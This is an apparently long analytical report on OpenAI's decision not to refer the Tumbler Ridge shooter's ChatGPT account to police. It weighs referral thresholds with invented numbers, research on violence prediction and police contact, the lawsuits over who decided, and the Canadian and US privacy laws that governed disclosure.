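Premier Eby called the changes "cold comfort" to the people of Tumbler Ridge (Osman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*). By September his government was alleging in its lawsuit that OpenAI had never delivered the reforms it promised (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). OpenAI has since published a count of its referrals, so it is evidently making them. It is harder to establish whether the RCMP has its direct contact, because neither side seems to have confirmed it.

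### What O'Leary and Altman conceded

When O'Leary said that OpenAI would now refer the June account to the police, she conceded that the old rule had missed a case they should have seen. She attributed the change to the company's "continued learnings", and did not concede that reviewers had misapplied the old rule or suggest that a report would have prevented anything. Her statement can't be checked, because OpenAI can no longer judge the account without knowing whose it was. It would be more useful to know whether OpenAI now refers similar accounts that belong to strangers, but only detailed referral data could show that.

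O'Leary had expressed sorrow about the deaths but no regret about the decision. In April 2026, Altman apologised for the company's silence, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*).

Even so, a person can sincerely regret not doing something that seemed unnecessary at the time. In the passages that Futurism and Quiroz-Gutierrez quote, Altman did not write that his staff had broken the rule, that the rule had been wrong or that a call would have saved anyone. The pending lawsuits gave him obvious reasons not to say any of these things. He did promise to work with Eby and with Darryl Krakowka, the mayor of Tumbler Ridge, to prevent similar attacks.

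OpenAI published its post on referrals a few days after the apology. As Futurism pointed out, the post does not mention Tumbler Ridge. It describes the criteria as flexible but omits that the company had already named a real account they would catch.

### Strict and loose rules in an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that OpenAI's reviewers escalate 1,000 cases a year, and that 5 of them involve users who will attack someone if the company only bans them. The other 995 involve users who would not attack anyone. The company can choose between a strict rule for reporting users to the police and a looser one.

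| Rule | Referrals | Future attackers referred | Innocent users referred | Innocent users per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 2 | 48 | 24 |
| Looser | 400 | 4 | 396 | 99 |
| Added by loosening | 350 | 2 | 348 | 174 |

The last row matters most to a company thinking of loosening its rule. The looser rule's average of 99 innocent users per attacker includes the two attackers whom the strict rule would have caught anyway. Loosening the rule catches two more attackers but also reports 348 more innocent users, or 174 for each added attacker. This ratio is higher because the clearest cases go to the police under either rule, so the cases that loosening adds are weaker.

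The police also won't stop every attacker the company refers. If a report prevents an attack about 1 time in 5, the rough guess for Tumbler Ridge, referring two more attackers a year would prevent 0.4 attacks a year. The company would then report 870 extra innocent users for each attack prevented.

Lowering the threshold may still be worthwhile, even though only 1 in 175 of the added referrals concerns a real attacker. In the starting case of the earlier inequality, where a report works only 1 time in 10, a referral was justified if the chance that it concerned a real attacker was above about 1 in 1,000. On those numbers, loosening the rule is clearly right, and it stays right until a needless report does nearly six times as much harm as the starting case assumed.

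The result depends heavily on how rare attackers are. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 escalated cases involve attackers, instead of 5 in every 1,000, and each rule still refers the same share of attackers and the same share of innocent users.

| Future attackers among escalated cases | Innocent users per attacker, strict rule | Innocent users per attacker, looser rule | Innocent users per extra attacker |
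|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 | 24 | 99 | 174 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 241 | 994 | 1,748 |

Now only about 1 in 1,750 of the added referrals concerns an attacker, which is below the break-even point of 1 in 1,000, so loosening the rule is not worthwhile. If a report works 1 time in 5, the break-even point falls to about 1 in 2,000, and loosening the rule is narrowly worthwhile again. OpenAI could know roughly how many cases it escalates, but it can't know how many of those users would have attacked someone, especially once the police have stepped in.

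### Better judgement and a lower bar

A company might also catch more attackers by judging cases better, though the example assumes it can only lower its threshold. If experts helped reviewers catch 4 of the 5 attackers with 150 referrals instead of 400, the company would refer 49 more innocent people for each extra attacker caught, rather than 174. OpenAI's changes combine the two approaches. Dropping the requirement for a target, means and timing lowers the threshold, while bringing in specialists is supposed to improve the judgement.

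Research on violence risk gives reason to doubt that specialists can do this well. *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour* (Fazel, Singh, Doll and Grann, 2012) combined results from 73 samples of 24,827 people, mostly prisoners and psychiatric patients. The tools for predicting violence rated 92 per cent of those who later became violent as moderate or high risk, along with 64 per cent of those who did not. At those rates, the invented 1,000 cases would produce referrals for about 4.6 of the 5 attackers and 637 innocent users, or 138 innocent users for each attacker referred.

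Reviewers could make fewer mistaken referrals by referring only the high-risk group, though they would miss more attackers. They also have less information than the assessors in these studies, who often had interviews and years of records. On the other hand, the tools were mostly used to predict ordinary assaults, and a long chat history may reveal more about someone's private thoughts than a prison file does.

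A company can find some of the missing information itself. In *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star, Yahoo's chief information security officer, Sean Zadig, described how his staff research a user before deciding whether to report a threat. They look at where the person lives, what the person has posted elsewhere, and whether the person seems to have the means to act. A similar search might have turned up Van Rootselaar's YouTube channel about guns. But these searches mean the company investigates more of its users' lives, including those of the many who turn out to be harmless.

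Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, told the same newspaper that a chatbot conversation is in some ways easier to judge than a search query because it contains much more text. He also named researchers who test chatbots as a source of false positives, because they write threats meant to sound credible.

### OpenAI's count of its referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September. This appears to be its only published count of referrals over violence. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot check the number.

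Without an earlier figure, nobody can tell how much the new criteria increased reporting. The closest baseline is Marple's recollection that during his time at OpenAI, in 2024, the investigations team mainly told the police about child-exploitation material, as federal law requires. This suggests that referrals over violence used to be uncommon. But OpenAI has also gained users and improved its detection since then. After a man used ChatGPT to prepare the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025, the company set up an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, where software alerts staff to alarming accounts. So referrals could have grown a great deal even if the criteria had stayed the same.

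Two hundred referrals in the quarter would be only about one for every 4 million ChatGPT users, based on the 800 million weekly users reported in the Star's article. At that pace, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year. Under the inequality's starting numbers, one would-be mass killer among those 800 would be just enough to justify reporting all of them. This suggests that the present rule is not far too loose, but it is little evidence about whether the weakest referrals are justified, and the case for loosening the rule depends mainly on those.

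Real referrals also cover more than the future attackers in the invented example. OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt "violent plots", and linked to two news reports. According to Rijo, one is about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Brazilian authorities accuse the farmer of spending two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

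The Brazilian authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. That puts his arrest in June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter it was counting. He denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies, which could matter if the replies made the exchange look more like fiction or egged him on. The referral may have saved a child, but if the accusation is false, a man spent nearly two months in custody because of a conversation with a chatbot.

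Neither OpenAI nor the RCMP appears to have published how many referrals Canadian police have received since February 2026. If 3 per cent of the 200 concerned Canadians, which is only a guess, police forces across the country would have received about 6 in three months, few enough to look into easily. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but according to Rijo it has not committed to including referral counts by country.

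Two other sets of figures are easy to confuse with referrals. Police sometimes ask OpenAI for a user's data in an emergency. OpenAI received 10 such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. In the same period, it sent 126,597 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house that passes them to the police. That is roughly 300 times the rate of its referrals over violence, although OpenAI says several reports can concern one user. The law requires the child-safety reports, and illegal images are usually easier to recognise than a dangerous intention.

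Other AI companies have disclosed even less. Google, Meta and Anthropic do not appear to have published totals comparable to OpenAI's. One known case is Anthropic's report to San Francisco police about the man who said he had been joking. In late February, Solomon told BetaKit that the federal government had not yet met with those three companies about their rules for escalating cases but intended to.

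### The harm of a needless police visit

OpenAI worried that a needless police visit could distress people. This is hard to test because no study seems to have followed people wrongly reported by an AI company. The evidence comes from other kinds of police contact, and the worst outcomes are much better documented than the ordinary ones.

Police visits are sometimes fatal. In June 2020 an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot dead Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellness check. The officer said she came towards him with a knife. In 2017 police in Wichita, Kansas, killed Andrew Finch at his front door after a hoaxer reported a shooting and hostages at his address. *Deadly Force*, a 2018 database from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, lists more than 460 people who died in encounters with Canadian police between 2000 and 2017. About 70 per cent had mental health or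 substance abuse problems.

The risk of a single visit can't be calculated from these deaths, because the database leaves out the far larger number of encounters in which nobody died, and many of the people in it were armed or already in a crisis when officers arrived. The risk from one visit must be very small. But a report that someone has been writing about mass shootings may well make officers more nervous than an ordinary wellness check would, and many of the people OpenAI reports are probably mentally ill.

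Lesser harms are more common and harder to measure. *Aggressive Policing and the Mental Health of Young Urban Men* (Geller, Fagan, Tyler and Link, 2014) reports a survey of 1,261 men aged 18 to 26 in New York. Those whom the police had stopped more often, or more intrusively, reported more anxiety and symptoms of trauma. The men were surveyed only once, so some may have been anxious before any stop. Del Toro, Lloyd, Buchanan and colleagues (2019) partly avoided this problem by surveying teenage boys, most of them Black or Latino, four times. Boys whom the police had stopped reported more delinquent behaviour 6, 12 and 18 months later, even after the researchers allowed for earlier delinquency. Psychological distress explained part of the link.

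Street stops differ greatly from a visit to a teenager's home, where the officer may be polite and the parents may be relieved that someone has come. The studies still support OpenAI's claim that police contact can hurt a young person who has done nothing wrong, but they do not show that this harm comes close to outweighing a real chance of preventing a massacre.

### Lessons from other reporting systems

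Marple wants chatbot companies to file reports like those banks file on suspicious transactions, but the banks' experience is not encouraging. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for its 2018 report *Getting to Effectiveness*. They had filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports in a year, and at the median institution law enforcement followed up on about 4 per cent. Banks want lighter reporting duties, which gave them a motive to publish a low figure. Investigators can also search old reports without contacting the bank, so the figure may not count every report they used.

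In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, the economist Előd Takáts (2011) explained that if the government fines banks heavily for failing to report a criminal but not for reporting an honest customer, banks protect themselves by reporting almost everything. The police then cannot pick out the reports that matter. OpenAI is in a similar position. It faces more than thirty lawsuits over one report it didn't make, while a user whom it needlessly reports may never find out why the police came. Whatever threshold the company sets, its reviewers have a strong reason to report cases that fall below it.

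Child-safety reporting shows how a large volume of reports can strain the police. Grossman, Pfefferkorn, Thiel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people at technology companies, NCMEC and police forces for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. Officers said they had too many reports and struggled to tell which ones would lead to a child in danger. Estimates of the share that ended in an arrest ranged from about 5 to 8 per cent. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warned The New York Times that more reports about chatbot conversations might also overwhelm the police, who can do little with those that are not "timely, relevant and actionable".

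Police can also keep data on people who were reported needlessly. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, obtained police figures on 4,192 reports that NCMEC sent to Ireland in 2020. Police confirmed abuse material in about 20 per cent of them and found that about 11 per cent involved no such material, but they kept data on people they had cleared.

Broader reporting rules do not always identify more cases. *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) used national data from 2013 to compare American states that require every adult to report suspected abuse with states that require only certain professionals to do so. Rates of confirmed physical abuse were no higher where everyone had to report, and reports there were less likely to be confirmed, mainly because of reports from the general public.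 States differ in many other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive. OpenAI's trained reviewers also have more in common with the professionals than with the public.

The closest parallel to judging whether a person is becoming dangerous is Britain's Prevent programme. Since 2015, British schools, hospitals and councils have had a legal duty to help stop people being drawn into terrorism, and their staff refer people who worry them to Prevent. The Home Office counted 6,922 referrals in the year to March 2024. The programme took on 512 of these people, or 7 per cent, for specialist support. The other referrals were not all mistakes, because the programme passed some of those people to different services. Between 2019 and 2021, teachers referred a boy named Axel Rudakubana three times, as OpenAI's worried employees wanted to do with Van Rootselaar, but officials closed his case each time.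 In July 2024 he murdered three girls in Southport. A government review concluded that the officials had paid too much attention to his lack of a clear ideology.

A reporting duty could even make violence more likely if dangerous people stop confiding in anyone. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared homicide rates in American states before and after they required therapists to warn people whom a patient had threatened. It estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by 5 per cent, perhaps because patients avoided treatment or kept quiet in it. An effect that large is hard to believe, since only a small share of killers can have been in therapy and changed their behaviour because of the law. But the study is some of the only direct evidence on whether reporting drives people away, and its result is consistent with what OpenAI's defenders would expect.

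### Steps short of the police

OpenAI has begun to add responses between banning a user and referring them to the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it shuts their child's account over violence. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening.

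An alert to a parent does much less harm than a police visit if the teenager is not dangerous, so a company can justify sending one on weaker evidence. For Van Rootselaar it might have been the most useful step, because her mother could have done something about the guns. OpenAI had no such system in June 2025. It introduced parental controls that autumn, and they work only for families that choose to link their accounts. Van Rootselaar turned 18 on 4 August 2025, so an alert designed for teenagers would have had to come from her first account or within weeks of the ban.

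## Who made the decision, and why?

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's leaders did not honestly judge how dangerous Van Rootselaar was, and that executives who were worried about the company's image overruled investigators who wanted to tell the police. OpenAI denies this, but it does not appear to have named the person who made the final decision. The best defence of the decision assumes that the leaders' judgement of the danger was honest.

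### From unnamed leaders to Chris Lehane

The Journal's February article, as other outlets reported it, did not identify who made the decision. O'Brien writes that employees encouraged "company leaders" to contact the authorities, and The Decoder refers only to management. Either term could mean Altman or the head of a single department.

The Decoder also describes a procedure that let human reviewers contact the police themselves if they saw an immediate risk of serious physical harm. If reviewers had that power in June 2025, it is odd that the worried employees needed to persuade anyone. Perhaps a referral required a manager's approval in practice, or perhaps these employees accepted that the case did not meet that standard and wanted an exception.

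In April 2026 the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman. They blamed the company's leaders but had not yet identified which of those leaders made the decision. Plaintiffs can sue a chief executive like Altman over his company's actions without claiming that he personally decided on them.

The thirty complaints of 2 September blame OpenAI's global affairs team and its head, Chris Lehane, a political strategist who once worked in the Clinton administration. The team handles public relations, public policy and political relationships. According to Bond, the plaintiffs allege that Lehane and Altman approve decisions about whether to report safety concerns to the police. One plaintiff, Deidre Rushlow, who teaches seventh grade at the school, alleges that the June decision came from Lehane or "someone in his chain of command" and that Altman ratified it. Lehane is not a defendant.

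British Columbia's complaint, filed less than three weeks later, gives Altman a larger role. Bot Mutiny reports that the province accuses him and other leaders of overruling the safety staff, whereas in Rushlow's version he approved someone else's decision. The province cites the Journal's whistleblowers, but the February article does not seem to have named Altman, so the province may be relying on later reporting or inferring his role from his position. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* summarizes the complaint as blaming "company leadership".

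When the province sued, it probably had no inside information about the decision. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give it the chats. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have shared its staff's discussion of them.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the account | Who decided | Basis |
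|---|---|---|---|
| February | The Journal | Unnamed leaders | Unnamed sources |
| April | Families of seven victims | Leaders not yet identified | Allegation |
| 2 September | Thirty people present at the shooting | Lehane or someone in his chain of command, with Altman's approval | Allegation "on information and belief" |
| 2 September | Jason Kwon, for OpenAI | Not Lehane | Emailed statement |
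| 21 September | British Columbia | Altman and other leaders | Allegation citing the Journal's sources |

### What "on information and belief" means

Rushlow's complaint makes its claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff has reason to think it is true but does not know it first-hand. US federal courts allow such claims because the other side often has the evidence when a lawsuit begins. The lawyer who signs the complaint must still make a reasonable inquiry first and believe that further investigation will probably turn up supporting evidence.

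The phrase "on information and belief" is routine. In its counterclaims against Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) alleged facts about its own acts "upon knowledge" and other facts on information and belief. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can't claim that kind of knowledge, because the acts they describe are OpenAI's.

The wording suggests that the lawyers inferred the claim, not that they made it up. In the passage Bond quotes, they reason from a general practice, that Lehane and Altman approve referral decisions, to the conclusion that one of Lehane's people made this one. A former employee could have described the practice to them without knowing anything about Van Rootselaar. The phrase "or by someone in his chain of command" also suggests that they could not yet connect any one person with the decision.

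### Kwon's denial

Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a statement emailed to NPR. He called it "so frustrating" that a lawyer suing the company was making false claims about its teams and about people "who were not involved in the process". He said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in "our original referral decision" or that the investigators report to Lehane in any way. He called it "completely untrue" that the people at the centre of these decisions don't prioritise safety, or that "political" or "public relations" factors play any part.

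Kwon said the Intelligence and Investigations team and the legal department both report to him. By his account, they set the standards for reporting users to the police and apply them to difficult cases. They look for warning signs of violence while protecting users' privacy, and consult experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement.

Kwon also wrote in the statement that these employees chose the work because they care about keeping people safe, and that they know they may face a decision "they'll think about for the rest of their lives". He said he thinks about the victims and their families every day. He said OpenAI had approached the lawsuits with respect for the families and would continue to engage in good faith.

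Kwon is in a good position to know who took part, but he is also defending teams that he runs, and he did not make the statement under oath. Still, his denial about Lehane is specific, and a single email could disprove it. A senior executive would be taking a serious risk by making such a claim falsely during a lawsuit. Kwon's denial that Lehane personally took part seems more credible than the plaintiffs' allegation that he did, which they present as an inference.

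### What the denial leaves open

Kwon did not say who made the final decision. His description of the company suggests it was someone in the investigations team or the legal department, or Kwon himself as the head of both. The remarks Bond quotes do not show whether Kwon took part.

He did not mention Altman's role either. Altman's apology doesn't clarify that role, because "we did not alert law enforcement" is true whether he made the decision, approved it or first heard of it after the shooting. Kwon's denial also doesn't clearly cover Lehane's subordinates. One of them could have joined the discussion, or given an opinion on how Canada's government might react, without Lehane knowing.

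The denial also covers only political and public relations motives. It does not rule out that someone opposed a referral because of the risk of lawsuits or the cost of handling thousands of similar cases. Kwon said his teams put safety first, which implies that such concerns did not decide the matter, but he did not address them directly.

The Journal's account and Kwon's could both be correct. If the investigators wanted to call the police and a senior lawyer told them the case did not meet the threshold, the Journal's sources could fairly say that leaders had declined, and Kwon could fairly say that Lehane had nothing to do with it. The plaintiffs would then be right that somebody overruled the investigators but wrong about who. Kwon could rule this out by saying that the investigators never recommended a referral, but he did not say so to NPR.

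### The alleged motive

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's leaders feared that reporting Van Rootselaar might set a precedent for reporting many other users, bring bad publicity, and hurt the company's plans to list on the stock market. MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting* (2026) quotes a stronger accusation, that Altman and his team "knew what silence meant for the citizens of Tumbler Ridge". Nothing published so far supports the idea that anyone at OpenAI expected an attack on the town.

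OpenAI said the account fell short of its threshold, and that reason could explain the decision on its own. The rule required a threat to be both credible and imminent. According to the plaintiffs, the investigators found the threat credible, but the finding, as Bond quotes it, does not describe the threat as imminent. A manager who cared nothing about publicity could have applied the rule to that finding and declined to call the police.

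But OpenAI could have set a high threshold for contacting the police partly to avoid becoming known for reporting its users. If so, its staff could have applied that threshold honestly in June 2025 and still reached the decision that a commercial motive would favour. Who wrote the rule may therefore matter as much as who applied it, and OpenAI has identified neither.

Of the three alleged fears, the fear of setting a precedent is the most plausible. A company with hundreds of millions of users would naturally ask what else it would have to report if it reported this account. That concern isn't necessarily selfish, since OpenAI's defenders raise it too, on behalf of harmless users. If an internal message showed that a manager worried about precedent, it would matter a great deal whether the manager was thinking of those users or of the company's costs and reputation.

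Fear of bad publicity is a weaker explanation. Police would probably have kept a referral confidential, at least at first, whereas not reporting risked a scandal if the user later killed someone. Two months after the decision, OpenAI also voluntarily announced that it might report dangerous users, which is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of being known for it. However, the company published that announcement on the day a family sued it over their son's suicide, so it may have felt pressure to show it was acting. The angry reaction to the announcement also showed that a fear of bad publicity would have been realistic.

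The timing makes the stock-market motive less likely. A listing was still a distant prospect in June 2025. OpenAI was negotiating a corporate restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and did not complete it until October. The negotiations and the need to raise money gave its leaders reasons to avoid controversy, but this does not show that they weighed a listing against this particular report. The plaintiffs have not publicly produced a message or a witness that connects the two.

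### Marple's view from 2024

Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, now co-directs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that works to identify risks from AI. He told Bond that incidents like Tumbler Ridge show the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

Marple's remarks concern the incentives of AI companies in general. Bond says he worked at OpenAI in 2024, the year before the decision, and the company may have changed its procedures after he worked there, especially since its AutoInvestigator channel came later. His remarks support outside review of AI companies' safety decisions, but they are not evidence that money influenced this decision.

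His recollection that the team mostly reported child-exploitation material is more useful here. If this was still true in mid-2025, reporting violent chats to a foreign police force would have been unusual. That could explain why so many people discussed the account and why some took it to senior managers. It also makes the fear of setting a precedent more believable, because there may have been few earlier cases to follow.

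### The threat to OpenAI's own offices

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices and alerted local police to a threat against its staff. The plaintiffs point out that OpenAI did this while acknowledging it had no sign of an active or imminent attack. They argue that privacy and the imminence rule stopped mattering to OpenAI when its own people were in danger.

*Wired* reported at the time that OpenAI had warned employees about a man once associated with an activist group opposed to advanced AI. According to the warning, he had expressed interest in physically harming employees and had previously been at the company's offices.

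This differs from the Van Rootselaar case. OpenAI knew who the intended victims were, and the man had already been to their workplace. Van Rootselaar had reportedly named only a mall, probably far from her home. OpenAI was also acting as a possible victim and as an employer with a responsibility to its staff. And nothing in the public accounts suggests that the warning came from the man's private ChatGPT conversations, so the company may not have had to disclose any to call the police.

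The plaintiffs' comparison still makes the June threshold look too strict. OpenAI evidently believed that police could help with a danger that was not yet imminent, and the employees who wanted to report Van Rootselaar may have believed the same. The comparison is much weaker evidence of a corrupt motive, because most people call the police sooner when they are the ones in danger. A closer comparison would be a ChatGPT user who, in mid-2025, wrote about attacking OpenAI's offices. If OpenAI reported that user on evidence no stronger than it had against Van Rootselaar, the difference would be hard to defend.

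### The Journal's report on other users

The Journal later reported that OpenAI's staff had raised alarms about other users whom the company did not report to the police. If so, the June decision was probably part of a pattern.

The series of disagreements helps the plaintiffs in one way, since it suggests that the company repeatedly heard warnings from its own staff and did nothing beyond its usual enforcement. But it also counts against a motive specific to this case. Either a strict threshold, applied consistently, or a standing commercial reluctance to start reporting users would produce such a series, and the pattern alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

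It would help to know how many alarms staff raised in the same period, how many led to referrals, and what happened to the users the company didn't report. Journalists are more likely to hear about cases that still trouble employees than about cases where everyone soon agreed the user was harmless.

### The records that could settle it

Some fairly ordinary company records would probably identify the decision-maker:

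- **The case file** should show who closed the case, who approved the ban and whether anyone marked the account for referral.
- **The investigators' written assessment** would establish whether they recommended telling the RCMP, and whether they thought the danger was imminent.
- **Messages from the debate** would show who took part, including anyone from Lehane's team, and what reasons they gave at the time.
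- **The referral policy in force in June 2025** should specify who had the authority to approve a report. Earlier drafts might reveal why the threshold was so high.
- **Files on similar accounts from the same months** would offer the best test of motive. If OpenAI reported other users on weaker evidence, its explanation would be in trouble.

Testimony under oath could supply the missing information. Kwon, Lehane and Altman could each explain their part in the decision, and the employees who took part could say whom they tried to persuade.

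Neither these records nor any such testimony appears to have become public by 8 December 2026. Some coverage of the September complaints mentions internal messages in which safety staff called Van Rootselaar a "credible and specific" threat. The messages would be important evidence, but nobody seems to have published them. Their reported wording also differs from the finding that Bond quotes, so one or both may be a lawyer's paraphrase.

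The documents the court has begun to release are unlikely to identify the decision-maker. Judging by Owen's account of the latest filings, they mainly concern the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. Dow Jones, which publishes the Journal, had asked the court to unseal records in the case. Judge Corley denied the request as moot in her 3 December order, according to Bot Mutiny.

The internal records are most likely to come out through the lawsuits, because plaintiffs can demand documents and question witnesses if their cases last long enough. A settlement might have kept everything confidential. In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), David Eby says that OpenAI walked away from mediation, and he blames this for the September complaints. But OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, and a dismissal could end them before anyone testifies.

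OpenAI has also asked the court to send the lawsuits to Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports the company's argument that the police officers, mental health workers and school officials are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them to give evidence. That is a good argument on the question of what caused the shooting, but the same reasoning favors California on the June decision, because most of the people who took part in it presumably work in or near San Francisco. A Canadian court would normally need an American court's help to question any who refused to come, and the coroner's inquest would face much the same difficulty.

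OpenAI might also withhold some records as confidential communications with its lawyers because, according to Kwon, its legal department helps decide these cases. This protection covers requests for legal advice and the advice itself, but usually not facts such as who made a decision. The plaintiffs may therefore find it easier to learn who decided than why.

Even the reasons might not stay secret. In a New York copyright case, a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI had given up this protection for messages about why it deleted some datasets (Mealey's, *Magistrate Judge Orders OpenAI To Produce Dataset-Deletion Communications*, 2025). OpenAI had disclosed some of its reasons while changing its position, and had made its state of mind an issue in the case. The ruling doesn't bind the California court, but if OpenAI argues there that its staff honestly believed the account fell short of the threshold,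 the plaintiffs could argue similarly to see what those staff wrote.

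## What the law required and what it requires now

According to Kwon, OpenAI's lawyers help set its referral threshold, so the law may have shaped the June 2025 decision. But it almost certainly did not require a report. No statute in Canada, California or the United States seems to have required a chatbot company to tell the police about a user who wrote about shooting people. Canadian privacy law allowed for a report, but American privacy law is less clear, mainly because the police were foreign. A federal court in San Francisco now has before it the separate question of whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty under negligence law.

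### No statute required a report

People generally have no legal duty to report a crime someone else is planning. Canada's Criminal Code makes an exception for treason. The US federal crime of misprision applies only to someone who knows of an actual felony and takes steps to conceal it, so it would not cover staying silent about a possible future shooting.

In June 2025, both the US and Canada required internet companies to report child sexual abuse material, but neither had a similar rule for threats of violence. Under the US law, online providers must report material they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and a provider as large as OpenAI risks a fine of up to $850,000 for a first wilful failure. Canada's law has been in place since 2011. Global News noted after the shooting that Canada's private-sector privacy law does not require companies to report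 illegal or troubling behaviour to the police.

### Canadian privacy law left room for one

The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) is Canada's federal privacy law for businesses. It normally forbids companies from disclosing someone's personal information without consent, but two of its exceptions could have applied here.

Section 7(3)(e) lets a company give a user's information to a person who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then tell the user in writing, without delay. Section 7(3)(d) lets a company give information to a government body on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. This exception has no comparable notice requirement.

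The emergency exception seems to fit better. Writing violent fantasies to a chatbot is not usually a crime, and a conviction for uttering threats requires proof that the speaker meant to intimidate someone or to be taken seriously. A planned massacre would be a crime, but OpenAI says it saw no credible or imminent planning. The act does not define "emergency", which leaves a company some discretion. In joint guidance in 2008, the privacy commissioners of British Columbia and Ontario told universities that privacy law did not stop them from disclosing a student's information in a crisis.

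The notice requirement would have obliged OpenAI to write to Van Rootselaar soon after contacting the RCMP, which might have made her more guarded before officers finished their checks. If OpenAI used this exception regularly, its users would also learn of its referrals from these letters, which makes the feared effect on people who confide in chatbots more plausible.

Still, the legal risk of a mistaken report was small. The federal privacy commissioner can investigate and recommend changes but cannot fine a company for an improper disclosure. A user would have to go to the Federal Court for damages, and would have little incentive to sue a company that had warned the police in good faith about talk of mass killing.

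### The American act and the foreign police

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what certain technology companies may disclose about their customers' communications. Under an emergency exception, a provider may give the contents of messages to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception does not require providers to disclose anything.

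It is doubtful that the act covers ChatGPT at all. Congress wrote it for businesses that let people send messages to each other, as email providers do, and for businesses that store or process data for the public. ChatGPT users mostly send messages to OpenAI's own system, and courts have held that a company doesn't become the first kind of business merely by receiving messages through its website. The second kind describes ChatGPT better, but the act protects the data such a business holds only if the business has no authority to access the contents for purposes other than storing or processing them. OpenAI reads some chats to enforce its rules and uses many to train its models.

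In 2026, OpenAI cited the act in trying to keep Van Rootselaar's chats sealed. Judge Corley found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press. The finding concerns what OpenAI proved in a dispute over court records, so it doesn't settle the question for other cases. It came a year and a half after the June 2025 debate.

If the act does apply, reporting to Canadian police creates a second difficulty, because the act defines a governmental entity as an agency of the United States or of a state or its subdivisions, which leaves out the RCMP. A provider may therefore disclose a customer's name and other account records to almost anyone outside the American government, including foreign police, but it needs some other exception to disclose what the customer wrote. The user's consent is one such exception, and OpenAI could argue that users consent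 by accepting a privacy policy that allows disclosures to protect the public.

More simply, OpenAI could have told the FBI, which is a governmental entity, and the FBI could have told the RCMP. Information about the Brazilian farmer took this route in 2026. A short summary sent straight to the RCMP might also have been lawful, unless it revealed what the messages contained.

| Law | Did it require a report? | Did it allow one? |
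|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA (Canada) | No | Yes in an emergency, with written notice to the user, or if a crime appeared to be coming |
| Stored Communications Act, if it covers ChatGPT | No | Yes to American authorities in an emergency; unclear for messages sent straight to the RCMP |
| Stored Communications Act, if it does not | No | Yes |

Both emergency exceptions resemble OpenAI's threshold of a credible and imminent risk, and the company's lawyers may have had them in mind. A cautious lawyer who thought the American act applied and saw no sign of an imminent attack could have advised against sending the chats. But OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly that the law prevented a referral. It has also conceded that it would refer the same account today, which counts against a legal explanation because neither act has changed since.

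### The Tarasoff case

The best-known American precedent on warning about a dangerous person is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a Berkeley student, told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university hospital, that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff, who was spending the summer in Brazil. Moore told the campus police and asked them to help have Poddar committed.

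Officers detained Poddar, decided he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter and ordered that no one take further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar killed her that October, after she came home.

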